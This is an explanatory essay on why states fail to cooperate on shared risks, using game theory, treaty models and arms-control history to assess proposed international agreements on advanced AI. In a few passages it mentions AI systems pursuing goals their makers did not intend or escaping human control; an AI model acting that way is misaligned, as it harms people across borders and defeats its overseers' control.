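# Why countries fail to cooperate on shared risks, and what that means for agreements on advanced AI

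## What a shared risk asks of states

A shared risk is a danger that threatens many countries and that none of them can remove alone. Epidemics are an old example. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* points out that ocean pollution, damage to the ozone layer and climate change also cross borders and cannot be solved by one country acting by itself. Political scientists and economists have studied for decades why governments so often fail to act together against such dangers, even when all of them would gain. The same question now comes up about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where proposals range from a warning line between two capitals to a worldwide ban.

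Protection against a shared risk is what economists call a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. If one country cuts its emissions, its neighbours get the same slightly cooler climate, and it can't charge them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes public goods that people produce by pooling something, such as volunteers for an army, from those they produce by holding back, such as clean air. Campaigners on AI are mostly asking states to hold back.

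Free riding means enjoying protection that others pay for without contributing. A country is tempted to free ride when its benefit depends mainly on what the others do, when contributing costs it more than its own contribution brings back, and when its choice hardly affects theirs. Its government can reason that if the others act, it will be protected anyway, and if they don't, its own effort will achieve nothing. Either way, it saves money by doing nothing. If every government reasons like this, no country provides the protection, so none can free ride on it.

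Cooperation is much harder among many parties than among a few. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours couldn't reach such an agreement, because each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

The wider term is "collective action problem", a situation in which parties that each follow their own interest all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether a danger fits that description depends on who counts as a party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is a free rider problem between nations. It is something worse between individuals, because people who are old and rich today pass most of the harm on to people who are young, poor or not yet born, and restraint would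 not have made the old and rich better off.

### No one to enforce a promise

Inside a country, the state can tax free riders and courts can enforce contracts. No authority can do this between countries, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than chaos. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a policy which benefits a country if others cooperate may be disastrous if they don't. Because every government knows this, they may all act in ways that leave them worse off, even when all of them are content with the world as it is. Sincere leaders can't solve this problem, because they can't bind their successors, who may be hostile.

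An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even though no outside authority compels it to. Such agreements exist. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) introduces a collection of studies whose contributors looked for simple strategies that states can use to change a situation so that cooperation suits them all.

### Two games

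Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of why cooperation is difficult. In both, two countries decide at the same time whether to cooperate (disarm, cut emissions, slow down) or defect. The first number in each cell is what country A gets, the second what country B gets.

The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives, looks like this:

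| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both finish with 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither side can do better by changing its own move alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The two did not defect every time, an early hint that repeating the game changes how people play.

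The other model is a coordination game, in which each side cooperates if it expects the other to. Its usual name is the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets less than it would have by cooperating, so neither has a reason to cheat a partner it can rely on. There are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare, and both players prefer the first. But each may still hunt hare for fear that the other will. If A puts the chance that B will cooperate at *q*, hunting stag is worth 4*q* to A on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A does better hunting stag only if it is more than 75% sure that B will cooperate. If A has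 no idea what B will do, hunting hare is the safer choice.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless because a country that becomes certain its partner will cooperate has even more to gain by cheating. A treaty has to change the payoffs through penalties or rewards, or set up a long relationship in which cheating now leads to losses later. In a stag hunt, by contrast, it may be enough for countries to talk, build trust and let each other see what they are doing. Jervis lists five ways to encourage cooperation in both games: increase the gains from mutual cooperation, reduce the harm to a country that is exploited, reduce the gains from exploiting others, make mutual defection worse for both sides, and strengthen each side's expectation that the other will cooperate.

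Governments don't always consider every possible outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, on the Persian–Afghan border, before Russia did. Nicholson considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build. Without that case, nobody can tell whether Britain would have preferred mutual restraint to an advantage of its own, which is the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

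Theorists made a similar mistake, according to *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), by treating the prisoner's dilemma as if it were the only problem of cooperation. In a coordination game among many countries, each country's best choice depends on whether enough others take part. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a catastrophe that begins beyond a known level of warming, which the large emitters can avoid only by acting together. Each then has good reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will. But the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if nobody knows where the threshold lies, as is the case for AI.

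### Which game is the AI race?

Writers on AI disagree about this, and the disagreement is less deep than it looks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ,

where *m*ᵢ is the country's own AI capability, *m*ⱼ the rival's, and *ψ* a number above zero for how much the rivalry matters. Safety work slows capability down. Whoever does more of it loses ground, so both sides do as little as they can get away with. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

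*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argue the opposite, that the race is a stag hunt because racing endangers even the winner. In *Against racing to AGI*, a country's payoff is 5 if neither country races but only 3 if it races alone.

Nobody has measured these payoffs. The security formula has no term for a disaster, so pulling ahead always appears beneficial. The stag-hunt table assumes that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, which is the claim in dispute.

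A large enough shared risk turns the prisoner's dilemma above into a coordination game. Suppose that whenever either country races, both bear an expected loss *d* (the chance of a disaster times the damage). A lone racer now gets 5 − *d*, the country that held back gets −*d*, and two racers get 1 − *d* each. Under mutual restraint, each still gets 3. Once *d* is greater than 2, a country gets less from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the best choice whatever the rival does. Trust still matters, because holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival does the same is above 1/(*d* − 1). That threshold is a half when *d* is 3 and a quarter when *d* is 5.

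More elaborate models show the same pattern. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

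*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and finds that a forced race can become a coordination game, and then a situation in which both prefer to pause, as the states come to see losing control of AI as more harmful. This finding calls for caution because the paper is a preprint without peer review, it assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Still, it is hard to avoid the common result that the game two governments are playing depends partly on how dangerous their leaders believe AI to be.

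Payoff tables also leave out most of what happens within and between governments. Scholars offer four main explanations for why cooperation fails. The first is free riding, in which each country leaves protection to others because it will benefit regardless. The second is rivalry, which leads states that fear each other to reject deals that would benefit both, because the rival might gain more. The third is that promises are unreliable, since a government cannot bind its successors and often cannot check whether the other side is keeping its word. The fourth is domestic politics, because leaders who want an agreement may be unable to win enough support from voters, legislators and industries at home.

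### Advanced AI as a shared risk

The case for treating AI as a shared risk rests on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Many other harms from AI are local. A biased hiring program, for example, harms people in one place, and one country's law can deal with it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the dangers by cause: people misusing AI, for instance to design a pathogen; AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend; and damage that builds up as societies come to depend on AI. A pathogen could spread beyond the country whose company built the model. A system that had escaped human control could also cause harm across borders, which is why Roussel and colleagues count loss of control as a harm to developer and rival alike. The countries at the first AI safety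 summit accepted the general point in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature".

Advanced AI involves few players, so the situation is closer to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand. The United States and China lead, and Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a two-state contest because so few places have the necessary talent and computing infrastructure. Companies build the systems. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, and China's include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

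American companies are ahead, but the size of their lead depends on whether it is measured in test scores, months of delay or stocks of chips, and there is no agreed measure. The size of the lead matters for cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a forced race is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, because cutting corners on safety could then decide who wins.

Some governments, including that of the United States, dispute that the risk calls for international rules. Many more are reluctant to regulate. Most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, objects that a halt by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the payoff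 tables, this is the zero a state gets if it stops while the other continues. The objection is strong against stopping alone but much weaker against a joint halt, unless the other side can cheat.

### The agreements under discussion

From the least ambitious to the most, the main proposals are these:

1. An incident channel, an agreed line by which one government can warn another of a dangerous AI event.
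2. Shared testing standards, so that countries check models for dangerous abilities in the same way and can compare results.
3. Licensing, under which a developer needs permission to build or run the most capable systems. Just Security likens controls on compute, the specialised chips and data centres behind AI, to the licensing of research on hazardous substances, because inspectors can examine hardware.
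4. Limits on training, which would cap or pause the development of more powerful models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
5. A ban on superintelligence. The same institute called for one in October 2025, to last until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it.

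Trusting the wrong partner does more harm further down the list. A government loses very little if it sets up a warning line that the other side never uses, but it could lose a great deal if it gives up superintelligence while its rival secretly continues to pursue it. A ban therefore needs far better ways to check compliance than a warning line does.

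## Models of free riding: when a treaty holds without an enforcer

A government invited to join a treaty has to decide whether to sign and, later, whether to comply. Checking compliance helps only with the second decision. Under international law, every country is free to stay out of a treaty, so even if the parties could monitor each other perfectly, some countries might prefer not to join and to leave the work to the others.

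The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups are especially prone to free riding. He argued that self-interested members of a large group won't act on a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless someone forces them or offers each a separate reward for contributing. Many social scientists of his day had assumed they would. Each member weighs the cost of contributing against its own share of the result. In Olson's notation, member *i* gets a fraction *F*ᵢ of the group's gain, and it keeps contributing only while *F*ᵢ times the group's gain from one more unit of the shared good is greater than the cost of that unit.

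Suppose a station to watch for new epidemics costs 20 and is worth 100 to a group of countries. With four equal countries, each gets 25, so any of them would build it alone. With ten equal countries, each gets 10, so none would build it alone. If one of the ten is large and gets 30% of the benefit, it will build the station even alone, and the other nine will share the remaining 70 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it might help to explain why large countries bear so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

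The large country also stops too soon. If a second station is worth another 50 to the group, the large country's share is 15, less than the cost, so nobody builds it. The large country could threaten to cut its own contribution unless the others pay more. But carrying out the threat would hurt it more than them, so they have little reason to believe it.

### A treaty among a hundred countries

Olson's argument mostly concerns members who act independently. Governments can also negotiate, and a treaty can make each country's effort depend on what the others do. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studied how much such treaties can achieve without an enforcer, and his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) developed the theory further. The simplest version of his model is in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

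In a simple model, each of 100 identical countries can act at a cost *c* = 3.5, and each act gives every country, including itself, a benefit *b* = 1. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so none does. If all 100 act, each gets 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

Countries first choose whether to sign. The signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does nothing, because that is best for itself. If *k* signatories act, each of them gets *k* − 3.5. With three or fewer, that is a loss, so they don't act. With four, each gets 0.5. The stable treaty has four members, the smallest *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*.

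No member gains by leaving. If one left, the three who remained would each lose 0.5 by acting, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. No outsider gains by joining, either. Each of the 96 outsiders gets 4 without acting, and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a fifth member. A larger treaty would shrink for the same reason. If a country left a treaty of five, the other four would carry on, and its payoff would rise from 1.5 to 4.

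*Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a treaty's incentives as a carrot and a stick. Members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also hurts them. In the example, the threat of doing less keeps countries in the treaty only when a single departure would end all action under it.

Raising the cost of acting produces much larger treaties:

| Cost of acting | Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each country would get if all acted | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
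|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 4% |
| 50.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 51 | 49.5 | 51% |
| 95.5 | 96 | 0.5 | 96 | 4.5 | 96% |

When acting costs 95.5, nearly every country signs, but even full cooperation would leave each only 4.5 better off. Barrett concluded that countries sustain the least cooperation where they need it most. The middle row complicates this a little, because a treaty of 51 members brings the world a total gain of about 2,500, compared with 386 in the first case and 432 in the last. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how much a treaty achieves.

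Free riding can survive even in a treaty that every country has signed. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) points out that negotiators can get every country to join by settling for light obligations, but then every party does too little.

### Why patience may not rescue a large treaty

The example above treats the treaty as a single decision, but governments deal with each other for decades. Game theorists have proved that players who are patient enough can sustain full cooperation in groups of any size by threatening to end it for good after one defection.

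Barrett doubted that anyone would believe this threat. After a defection, all 100 countries would gain by forgiving the offender and starting again, and nothing stops them from renegotiating. He therefore allowed only punishments that the punishers would want to carry out. The best strategy he found is called Getting Even. A country that has cheated for one round must then act for one round while the others do nothing.

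In the example, each punishing country gets 1 during that round, all of it from the cheat's effort. If they forgave the cheat at once, each would get 96.5, so they would forgive it, and the cheat knows this. With only four countries, each punisher would get 0.5 by forgiving and 1 by punishing, so the threat is believable. With a fifth country, forgiving would again be better for them. Barrett's two methods thus give the same limit.

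Other theorists have found ways around the limit. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* proposes a strategy in which countries respond to a shortfall in proportion to its size and soon return to full cooperation. Under certain conditions, no group of countries can gain by departing from this strategy or by renegotiating it. In Barrett's model, countries can only act or not act, so they cannot respond proportionately. Some later models produce large treaties by letting signatories choose how long the treaty binds them. The number four therefore depends on which choices and punishments one thinks are available to governments.

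### When only two countries matter

Now suppose there are just two countries and *c* lies between *b* and 2*b*. Neither will act alone, because it would get *b* − *c*, which is negative. If both act, each gets 2*b* − *c*, which is positive. If either refuses to sign, the other does nothing and both get nothing. Neither can gain by free riding, so both sign.

A third country changes this. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 1.5, a treaty is worthwhile with only two members, and the third country gets 2 by staying out but only 1.5 by joining. Barrett warns that theorists who study only two players miss a huge difference.

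If the United States and China are the only states whose choices matter for frontier AI, free riding alone does not explain why they have not agreed to limit it. An agreement would protect other countries that contributed nothing, but if those countries couldn't build the most capable systems anyway, their free riding would not make the agreement any worse for the two leaders.

The conclusion assumes, among other things, that both governments think joint restraint is worth what they give up for it. A government that considers the danger small, or the benefits of faster AI very large, may put *c* above 2*b*. It would then refuse a treaty because it expects to be worse off under one, not because it wants others to bear the burden.

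The model also assumes that signatories comply. If they might not, the two countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 1.5, a country gets 0.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if it alone cheats. Getting Even could deter cheating, because the cheat gains 0.5 in one round and loses 1 in the next, and the other country is better off punishing it than forgiving it. But this works only if the other country notices the cheating and there is a next round. With AI, a government might doubt both, because a rival could train a model in secret and might gain a permanent lead.

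Barrett also assumes that each country cares only about its own gains, not how they compare with a rival's, and acts like a single person with no parliament or industry to satisfy. His countries are identical and only one deal is on offer, so they have nothing to bargain over. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models bargaining as a separate stage before enforcement. If two governments expect a deal to last, they find it easier to enforce, but each also has more reason to hold out for better terms because the terms will bind it for longer. Two countries that would both gain from an AI agreement could therefore spend years arguing over who gives up what.

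Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI governance as a dilemma among many players rather than two, and considers it harder than nuclear arms control, partly because new developers can enter the field easily. The paper is weak evidence because it is preliminary, self-published and written with the help of AI. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because they think entry is difficult. Both views could turn out to be right at different times. If reaching a dangerous level of capability becomes cheap enough for a third or a tenth country, free riding becomes an obstacle again.

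### How protection adds up

In Barrett's model, an act is worth the same whoever performs it, and only the total matters. Greenhouse gas emissions roughly work this way. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that protection can add up differently. He imagined an island where each citizen builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines everyone's safety. Flood protection on this island is a "weakest link" good. For other goods, only the best effort matters, because one success protects everyone.

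Barrett applied these distinctions to global dangers in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could return from any country that had not eliminated it. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort, because one capable country could do it alone.

The temptation to free ride differs in each case. On Hirshleifer's island, a citizen whose neighbours have all built their dikes to two metres has good reason to do the same, because otherwise his own land floods, but building to three metres would be a waste. This is a coordination game like the stag hunt. The usual problem is that somebody can't afford his dike, which the others can solve by paying for it. When the outcome depends on the single best effort, each country may wait for another to act, though one with enough at stake will act alone, like the large country that builds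 the epidemic station.

Misuse is the AI danger closest to a weakest-link problem. If a developer in one country releases a model that helps people design a pathogen, strict rules elsewhere offer little protection once copies have spread. But paying the country with the weakest rules to tighten them may not work, because a country might keep its rules lax on purpose to attract companies.

Loss of control is only partly a weakest-link problem. Suppose that two developers each run an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. The combined risk is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one of them stops. Stopping alone therefore removes nearly half of the danger, whereas it would achieve nothing in a pure weakest-link problem. A government may still find the remaining 10% intolerable and insist that both developers stop.

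Safety research is closer to a single best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control very capable systems and publishes it, everyone can use it, so one rich country could sensibly pay for the work alone. Getting every developer to apply the method is again a weakest-link problem. Preventing the slower harms that build up as societies come to depend on AI looks more like a sum of efforts, to the extent that those harms cross borders at all.

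An agreement against the most sudden dangers would therefore need every state that can build the systems that pose them, and this gives each state bargaining power. Olson described the same difficulty in cartels. A firm that stays outside can sell more at the higher price the cartel creates, so a cartel usually needs every firm in the industry, and the last one to agree can demand most of the gain. A halt to AI training would face a similar problem if one country could keep training and take the lead that the others had given up.

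### Issue linkage and clubs

Governments can also change the payoffs through issue linkage, which means tying cooperation on one matter to rewards or penalties on another. Trade is the obvious candidate because a country can deny market access to a neighbour that did nothing for the climate, but can't deny it the benefits of a safer climate. This also makes trade agreements less vulnerable to free riding.

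*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives an example of how well trade penalties can work. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

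In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries use this lever against free riding on climate. *Earth stewardship* summarises the idea as a climate club whose members would give each other trade benefits denied to outsiders, who could join by adopting climate-friendly policies. In Nordhaus's version, members would put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members.

In the earlier example of 100 countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.5. Joining costs a country 3.5 and brings it 1 from its own act, a net cost of 2.5. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.05, a club of four imposes a total penalty of only 0.2, which outsiders would rather accept than join. Once the club has more than 50 members, the penalty exceeds 2.5 and every outsider wants to join. Both the tiny treaty and the universal one are now stable. Linkage has turned a free-riding problem into a coordination game,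 which is the best it can do according to *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019). Because the tariffs don't draw in outsiders until the club is already big, somebody has to bring in enough members first.

The example also leaves out what the tariffs cost the members who impose them. If an outsider still refuses to join, members gain nothing directly by punishing it and lose some trade, so they may not carry out the threat. The ozone treaty's threat to restrict trade with outsiders was believable, but Barrett doubts that a similar threat would be believable for climate, where penalties might have to cover nearly all goods. Such sanctions may also break the WTO's rule against discrimination. They can be unfair to poor countries that have little to gain from the public good, so Barrett argues that threats often need to be paired with compensation.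 Some scholars raise a more basic objection, that free riding is not what holds climate policy back.

A club for AI could offer access to advanced chips in exchange for accepting its rules. This might work well with a country that wants data centres but can't make the chips itself. It would be much less useful between the United States and China, because each would damage its own economy by cutting off the other, and a government that expects to lose its supply has a strong reason to start making its own chips.

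## Models of rivalry: relative gains, broken promises and the difficulty of checking

Barrett's model predicts that when only two countries are involved, they will sign any treaty worth having, yet rivals mostly keep arming. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. In principle, two rivals could agree to the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the money they would have spent on the race. Theories of rivalry explain why they seldom do by dropping two of Barrett's assumptions: that a government cares only about its own gains, and that it keeps its promises.

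### The security dilemma

A household can bar its windows without threatening its neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless ways to protect themselves. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but could use the same navy to raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

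The dilemma is strongest when a state would lose a lot by cooperating with a rival that doesn't. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does, so it needs fewer weapons and frightens its neighbours less. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, but Austria could not because it had strong powers all around it.

The strength of the security dilemma also depends on technology. The dilemma is weaker when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. AI fits the second condition poorly, because a model that finds holes in a country's own software so that engineers can close them can find the same holes in a rival's.

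Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. They know their own weapons are for defence, assume the rival knows it too, and take its objections as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a senator that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. British governments in the 1930s believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, and Jervis thinks the policy based on that belief helped to destroy Europe.

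### What the rival gains

A state may refuse a deal even if it is sure that nobody will cheat. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that governments care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival, because a partner that gains more today may use the difference against them later. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a deal brings A 2 and B 6. A accepts if *k* is below a half. Above that, it turns down a gain of 2 to deny B a gain of 6.

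The same concern about relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt described earlier, two loyal hunters get 4 each, while a hunter who deserts a loyal partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with nothing. If each hunter also gives weight *k* to the gap between their payoffs, deserting a loyal partner is worth 3 + 3*k*, while mutual loyalty is still worth 4. Once *k* is above a third, a hunter does better by deserting even when he is sure his partner will stay loyal, so reassurance no longer keeps him loyal.

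The security formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ, has the same form as Grieco's, with *ψ* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*). As *k* grows, *ψ* approaches 1, the point at which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and no deal can make both better off.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains block cooperation mainly when there are only two states, and that the effect fades quickly as the number of states grows. If state A refuses a deal because B would gain more, B may make a similar deal with C, leaving A behind both. Governments can also rebalance a lopsided deal by changing its terms.

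Only a few countries lead in advanced AI. This makes free riding less of an obstacle to agreements, but concerns about relative gains do the most harm when few countries are involved. How much harm they do depends on the proposal. A hotline for warnings would give neither side a significant advantage, whereas a joint halt would require the follower to give up its chance to catch up with the leader.

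### How long cheating can go unseen

Grieco was attacking the more hopeful theory of Robert Keohane, who had argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested governments can cooperate without a ruler if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Keohane thought international institutions help by making negotiation easier and giving governments better information about each other's actions. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* illustrates the logic with spy satellites. Each power leaves the other's alone because the other could shoot down its satellites in return.

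Retaliation deters cheating only if it comes soon enough, and a simple model shows how soon. Two countries play the earlier prisoner's dilemma in every period. A country that cheats alone gets *T* = 5, mutual cooperation gives each *R* = 3, and mutual defection gives each *P* = 1. Each country values a payoff in the next period at *δ* times the same payoff now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. *δ* is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. Both countries cooperate until one notices cheating, and then both defect for good. Cheating goes unnoticed for *L* periods.

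A country that always cooperates gets *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A cheat gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + *Pδ*ᴸ]/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperation survives if honesty is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both totals by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*ᴸ(*T* − *P*), and so

*δ*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If *δ* is 0.9, *δ*ᴸ is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so cooperation survives a lag of six periods but not seven. Honesty is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if hidden for seven. No punishment can support a lag longer than six periods, because the victim cannot push the cheat's payoff below *P*.

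The lag that matters is the time from the start of cheating to the victim's response, which may come long after the victim finds out. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, better sensors would shorten only part of the lag. In the example, the agreement fails if it takes five periods to detect cheating and two more to decide how to respond.

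A larger gain from cheating also shortens the lag that an agreement can survive. If *T* rises from 5 to 9, the longest lag it can survive falls from six periods to two. Jervis therefore recommends splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and neither can gain much from a single betrayal.

Patience helps with enforcement. If *δ* rises to 0.99, cooperation in the example can survive a lag of 68 periods. But Fearon objects that governments bargain harder over a deal they expect to last, and patience makes holding out more worthwhile. Suppose a country could have 3 per period now, or could hold out and get 1 per period during the talks and 4 per period afterwards. Holding out is worthwhile for up to three periods at a *δ* of 0.9, and for up to forty at 0.99. Neither side knows the least that the other would accept, so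 both have reason to bluff. Fearon thinks this describes the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the usual theory does.

### When the cheat can win outright

So far, the victim has always been able to punish the cheat. Suppose instead that there is a chance *p* that, by the time the cheating comes to light, the cheat has gained a lead its rival can never reverse, and so keeps its 5 for ever. The condition becomes

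*δ*ᴸ(1 − *p*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *p* is 1, the left-hand side is zero and the agreement fails however patient the countries are. With *δ* at 0.9 and a lag of one period, cooperation lasts as long as *p* is below about 44%. With a lag of six periods, a 6% chance of outright victory is enough to end it. In practice, *p* would probably rise with the lag, since a secret project would have more time to make progress.

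Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement can be possible even on a technology that could bring outright victory. If monitoring is perfect and reveals only whether a state is complying, a deal holds however great the temptation to cheat. The other side would learn of any cheating at once, so both would be back where they would have been without a deal. Until then, both save the cost of an arms race.

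For AI, the argument also requires that the honest side can restart as quickly as the cheat. A country that had broken up its research teams and sold its chips to comply with a halt would restart behind the cheat.

### Promises that shifting power undermines

War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree on its likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why they may not. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, where a government can't make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it. This can prevent agreement even when neither side is hiding anything.

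A growing rival creates this problem. If A and B share wealth of 100 a year, and both value each year's wealth at 0.9 times the previous year's, the whole flow is worth 1,000. The winner of a war would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 100. A has a 70% chance of winning today, so war is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 to A and 200 to B. Both would do better if A took 65 a year, worth 650, and B took 35, worth 350.

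Now suppose B is growing and will have the 70% chance next year. War will then be worth 600 to B, so B will no longer accept less than 60 a year. That leaves A with at most 40 a year, worth 400. Even if B handed over all 100 this year, A's total would be 100 + 0.9 × 400 = 460, which is less than the 600 it can expect from attacking now. B would gladly promise to keep accepting 35 a year, but A has no reason to believe it.

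Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large and rapid shifts in power lie behind many different explanations of war. The speed is essential because if A's chance of winning fell by only two percentage points next year, A would do better to wait, even if B drove the hardest possible bargain.

An AI race could produce a power shift of the dangerous kind. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the risks of racing, because a state that expects AI to give its rival control over everyone else has a reason to attack first, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use that power. An offer by the leading country to share the benefits of superintelligence later has the same weakness as B's promise. A cap on training at least addresses the cause, because it slows the shift in power.

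### Inspectors who see too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections meant to catch cheating often create a security problem. A deal needs enough transparency for one side to detect cheating, but the same access may expose secrets that would help that side in a war or an arms race. Suppose inspectors must be able to detect 70% of violations to deter cheating, but any access that detects more than 50% would reveal so much about the inspected country's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. No level of inspection would work in that case, but if better procedures raised the 50% limit to 80%, any level between 70% and 80% would.

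They trace the failure of inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war to this trade-off. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme, and to the office responsible for concealing such programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed inspectors at these sites although he no longer had the weapons, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had them.

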